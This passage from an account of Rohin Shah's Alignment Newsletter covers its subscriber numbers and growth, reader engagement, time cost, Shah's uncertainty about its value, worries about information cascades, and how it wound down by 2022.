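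He eventually got further with the subject. According to Shah's index, issue #127 led with Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. In 2021 he devoted issue #163 to Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a theory for working out what causes what without specifying in advance which features of the world matter. He combined summary and opinion this time, and warned that he had interpreted the results more freely than usual, so Garrabrant might not agree with him.

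## Who subscribed, what it cost and whether it helped

Shah's mailing list had two addresses for issue #1, 141 subscribers a week later and 889 by April 5, 2019. He published these figures in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, along with a list of the weeks when more than 25 people signed up.

### Seven good weeks

| Between issues | Subscribers | Gain | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
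| #1 and #2 | 2 to 141 | 139 | The announcement |
| #3 and #4 | 148 to 238 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| #14 and #15 | 328 to 405 | 77 | He no longer knew |
| #16 and #17 | 412 to 524 | 112 | A tweet by Miles Brundage |
| #17 and #18 | 524 to 553 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and promotion on LessWrong |
| #18 and #19 | 553 to 590 | 37 | Leftover effects of the two weeks before |
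| #30 and #31 | 653 to 689 | 36 | Rosie Campbell's blog post |

In those seven weeks he gained 520 of the year's 887 new subscribers, or 59 percent, compared with an average of about eight a week the rest of the year. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted a list of his favorite newsletters on July 23, 2018, and the tweet brought in about as many subscribers as 14 ordinary weeks. Campbell's recommendation in *Ai Newsletters* that October brought in about as many as four or five ordinary weeks.

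Shah did nothing to publicize the newsletter after the announcement. He considered it technical and "insider-y", and doubted that people who found it through publicity would know the basic arguments it relied on, though a few readers had told him it was reasonably easy to follow. After Campbell's post, no single week brought many new subscribers, but the newsletter still gained 200 over the next five months, which Shah attributed to word of mouth.

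### Who they were

The total of 889 surprised him, because so few people worked on AI safety. He estimated that even if most technical safety researchers and most people in AI strategy and policy had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the subscribers. On that estimate, more than three quarters of his subscribers were outside those fields.

He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Four belonged to what he called the x-risk community, people concerned with existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. Two were AI researchers sympathetic to that concern, three were interested in AI and existential risk, three were students and two worked with AI startups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find the other five. He had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more. He found it very hard to tell why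 the people he didn't already know had subscribed.

If the whole list resembled the sample, the first two groups would total about 210 people, close to the top of Shah's estimate for the field. But the sample had only 25 names, so the real number could easily be half that or nearly double.

One commenter tried to explain the number of subscribers from the size of the effective altruism movement. About 2,500 people answered the movement's survey each year, and the commenter guessed that this was between 10 and 70 percent of members, which gave a total of roughly 10,000. About 16 percent of respondents called AI risk a top priority. If half of those were considering a career in the field, there would be about 1,000 of them, close to the number of subscribers. Shah found this roughly plausible but would have guessed 100 to 200 from his own experience. The match is weaker than it looks, since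 the commenter's range for the survey allows anything from about 290 to 2,000 people, and the calculation doesn't account for how many of them had heard of the newsletter.

Shah guessed that some subscribers might follow AI safety out of intellectual interest, and that others might work on fairness or bias in AI, which he occasionally covered. People who studied the effects of AI without a technical background might want to know what it could do. He was still puzzled that these readers found the newsletter valuable, because he wrote for technical safety researchers and left a lot of jargon and shared intuition unexplained. The only explanation he found plausible was that he had overestimated how hard it was to read. He also considered that outsiders might use it only to find papers, wrongly think they understood it, or enjoy belonging to an elite who could follow the jargon.

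### Opens, clicks and silence

Just over half the subscribers typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15 percent clicked on a link. Shah understood that these rates were very high for an online mailing list, but he suspected that the usual averages included a lot of shopping emails, whose senders don't mind being ignored most of the time if they sell enough.

Email services usually count an open when the reader's email program loads a tiny image hidden in the message. A quick glance therefore counts the same as a full read, and readers who have images turned off may not be counted. The figures also exclude people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

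Clicks are even harder to interpret. A researcher who skipped a paper because Shah's summary showed it was irrelevant had got what he was offering, but lowered the click rate. By 2021 he had 2,443 subscribers, with an open rate of about 39 percent and a click rate of about 4 percent. Opens per issue had roughly doubled, from 450 to 950, while clicks had stayed at around 100. He suggested that readers were clicking less because his summaries now explained more and because he covered fewer items, which left fewer links to click. Both explanations are reasonable, but the numbers would look much the same if many subscribers had lost interest in the papers.

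In the first year, both rates had fallen as the list grew, then levelled off. He thought the most likely reason for the fall was that the keenest people had subscribed first. Readers might also have been getting bored without unsubscribing, and he recognised that keener new readers arriving by word of mouth could be hiding this. He could have checked with data on individual subscribers, but wrote that he didn't "care enough".

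Shah would have learned more from comments, but he got very few. On LessWrong, according to his index, issue #1 drew three comments and the next eleven issues drew none. Issue #13, which the site's moderators promoted, drew 12. The first 52 issues drew 67 comments in total, and 34 of those issues drew none. Shah heard from someone about the newsletter's content roughly once every three or four weeks, not counting one colleague at CHAI he talked to often.

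He thought people might be treating the newsletter as a list of links, which hardly calls for a reply. Or they might find nothing wrong with it, in which case he wondered whether he was only telling them what they already believed. He thought it most likely that he was telling readers things they hadn't known but agreed with at once, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way.

A frequent commenter offered a simpler explanation. Most readers got the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on LessWrong, and those who did might not care about the particular paper. The commenter suggested giving each important paper its own post on the Alignment Forum, where people could discuss it and correct Shah's summary before it went out by email. Shah expected hardly anyone else to comment on such posts but thought the idea was worth trying.

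### Fifteen hours an issue

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. By April 2019 Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks were adding another two to five hours between them, which roughly made up for the summaries getting longer. Almost all of the time went into reading and writing. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), Shah estimated that turning finished summaries into a published issue took around half an hour.

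Fifty-two issues at 15 hours each come to 780 hours, which fits his total of 700 to 800 for the year. He would have spent many of those hours reading and summarizing papers anyway, so he also estimated the time he spent only because of the newsletter. This was four or five hours a week at first, and rose to eight to ten as he became less interested in reading so many papers. If it rose about halfway through the year, the extra time comes to 312 to 390 hours, in line with his figure of 300 to 400.

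That is eight to ten weeks of full-time work for a PhD student. Shah compared it to the combined time he had spent on two research projects, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks. One project was on using the state of the world around people to infer what they want, and the other was on learning their biases.

Whether Shah's extra hours were worthwhile depends on how much time the newsletter saved other people. If only 100 people in the field read it, the low end of his estimate, and their time was as valuable as his, each would have had to save about four minutes an issue, beyond the time spent reading it, to make up for those hours. A researcher who skipped one irrelevant paper a week because of a summary would have saved far more than that, but nobody measured how often this happened.

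### What Shah thought it was good for

Shah listed five possible benefits. Technical researchers might learn more about areas outside their own, and newcomers might build up knowledge without a mentor. The newsletter might also improve the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers, by showing that someone who took speculative risks seriously could also write sensibly about current AI. It might make people more willing to listen to him and CHAI in future. The fifth was any benefit to subscribers outside the field, which he counted as zero because he knew so little about it.

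He still thought the first, his original aim of helping researchers learn about one another's work, was the most important. He was also least sure of it, and thought it "entirely possible" that this was not happening at all. He was fairly confident that the newsletter had helped his reputation and the field's, which he had not foreseen because he had not expected so many readers. But he wrote that these effects alone would not have been worth his time.

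His main evidence that the newsletter was helping was that people in the field kept thanking him. He concluded that it must be giving them something valuable, even if he couldn't say what. His best guess was that the newsletter was worthwhile on balance, but he thought there was a real chance he would change his mind if he understood what each reader got from it. People who find a newsletter useless seldom write to its author, so he couldn't tell from the thanks how many such readers he had.

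He attached a three-minute survey to the retrospective and asked for comments. Two years later he was just as uncertain about the newsletter's impact.

### What readers told him

One commenter gave him the answer he most wanted, saying that the newsletter's main value was in keeping up with all the research in the field, and that without it they would not know how to find the new papers and posts. Another found the summaries, the opinions and the section on general AI progress extremely helpful, and considered reading the newsletter a very good use of time.

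The other four people who said on LessWrong what they got from the newsletter were not researchers. One was a layman who helped with infrastructure for technical people and read it now and then to follow trends. Another did not understand most of it in detail but wanted a rough view of the field, and planned to go back through the archive if they ever took up the work seriously. A third liked seeing where Shah disagreed with a paper. The fourth was a second-year college student who hoped to work in computing ethics and looked up whatever a summary left unclear. The student laughed at Shah's theory about feeling part of an elite group and admitted, "that might be me at this point!"

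The student's habit is some evidence that the newsletter helped newcomers, a benefit Shah had expected to be small. He said he had not thought much about people who skimmed, because he didn't think he was adding much value for them. He also warned against concluding from the comments that everyone skimmed. Skimmers probably far outnumbered careful readers, so he would expect a handful of them to comment even if some people read carefully.

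### The risk of everyone reading the same thing

Shah worried most about information cascades. He thought nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so if he got something wrong, they might all come to believe it. Each might then grow more confident because the others agreed, even though few had checked the claim.

He was not very worried, because he covered so much that no single idea was likely to stick with everyone. Only a large idea that he kept repeating could spread so widely, and the best candidate was his opposition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI risk. As far as he could tell, their way of thinking was still common among researchers. He would also have been surprised if an established researcher adopted a whole outlook just because others held it. This is decent evidence that he had not converted the field to his views in a year, but he could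 have shifted opinion a good deal without anyone noticing.

A commenter thought the risk was very low, partly because Shah made it clear that his opinions were his own and not the authors'. Shah answered that people can also tell a journalist from the people the journalist writes about, and they still believe what they read. He was thinking of researchers reading outside their own areas. The commenter also argued that people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah agreed and called this the main reason he wasn't too worried, but he was not confident it was enough.

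He wanted researchers to learn about subfields they did not follow, but those are the subfields where they are least able to notice his mistakes. As a remedy, the commenter suggested having several people write opinions, ideally different ones on the same paper.

Four months later, Shah gave a similar reason for wanting more writers when he put out the call for contributors. He wrote that he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He hoped a larger team would reflect a wider range of opinion.

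Another commenter worried that someone might publish dangerous information and the newsletter would then bring it to many more people. Shah replied that he wrote only about public documents, that such cases would be rare, and that he could use his judgment when one came up. The commenter was less sure they would be rare, and pointed out that the newsletter was becoming a main source of alignment research for many of its readers. Shah agreed that it strongly influenced what safety researchers saw. But he thought dangerous information was most worrying when it reached people outside that community, where the newsletter had much less influence.

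His subscriber figures weaken his answer, since he estimated that most subscribers were outside the field. The answer is stronger if they mostly skimmed, as he believed. He worried less about confidential material, because he would not knowingly publish any, and if someone else had already leaked it, people would mainly lose trust in that person.

### What became of it

By the summer of 2019 Shah was sending issues only every other week and had a backlog of more than 100 articles. He had become more optimistic about his other work and no longer learned as much from reading papers. In August he advertised for writers, possibly paid, who were likely to contribute at least 20 summaries each. He took on six.

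The new writers got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule, and most wrote a fair number of good summaries. By 2021 more than half of Shah's nine contributors had stopped and the rest wrote only occasionally, so he was again writing most of it himself. He did not look for replacements because he now saw it as a newsletter about his own views. That was sensible for a personal newsletter, but it gave up much of the variety of opinion he had wanted in 2019.

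In May 2022 Shah had just over 2,600 subscribers, not many more than a year earlier. That summer he opened issue #172 by apologizing for a long hiatus, saying he had been busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He meant to start again but would not promise weekly issues. Issue #173 came out on July 21, 2022 in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition that Robert Miles recorded. It covered DeepMind's recent work on language models and appears to have been the last. Shah's LessWrong posts from July 2023 to November 2025 include no later issues and are mostly about research at Google DeepMind. In June 2026 the careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him as the company's head of AGI alignment and safety.

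Readers who wanted a similar digest in 2026 could choose between the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* and a regular roundup of new papers compiled by Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind. Hendrycks co-writes the *AI Safety Newsletter* about every two weeks for people with no technical background. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists Dotiwalla's roundup in *ai safety papers 2*.
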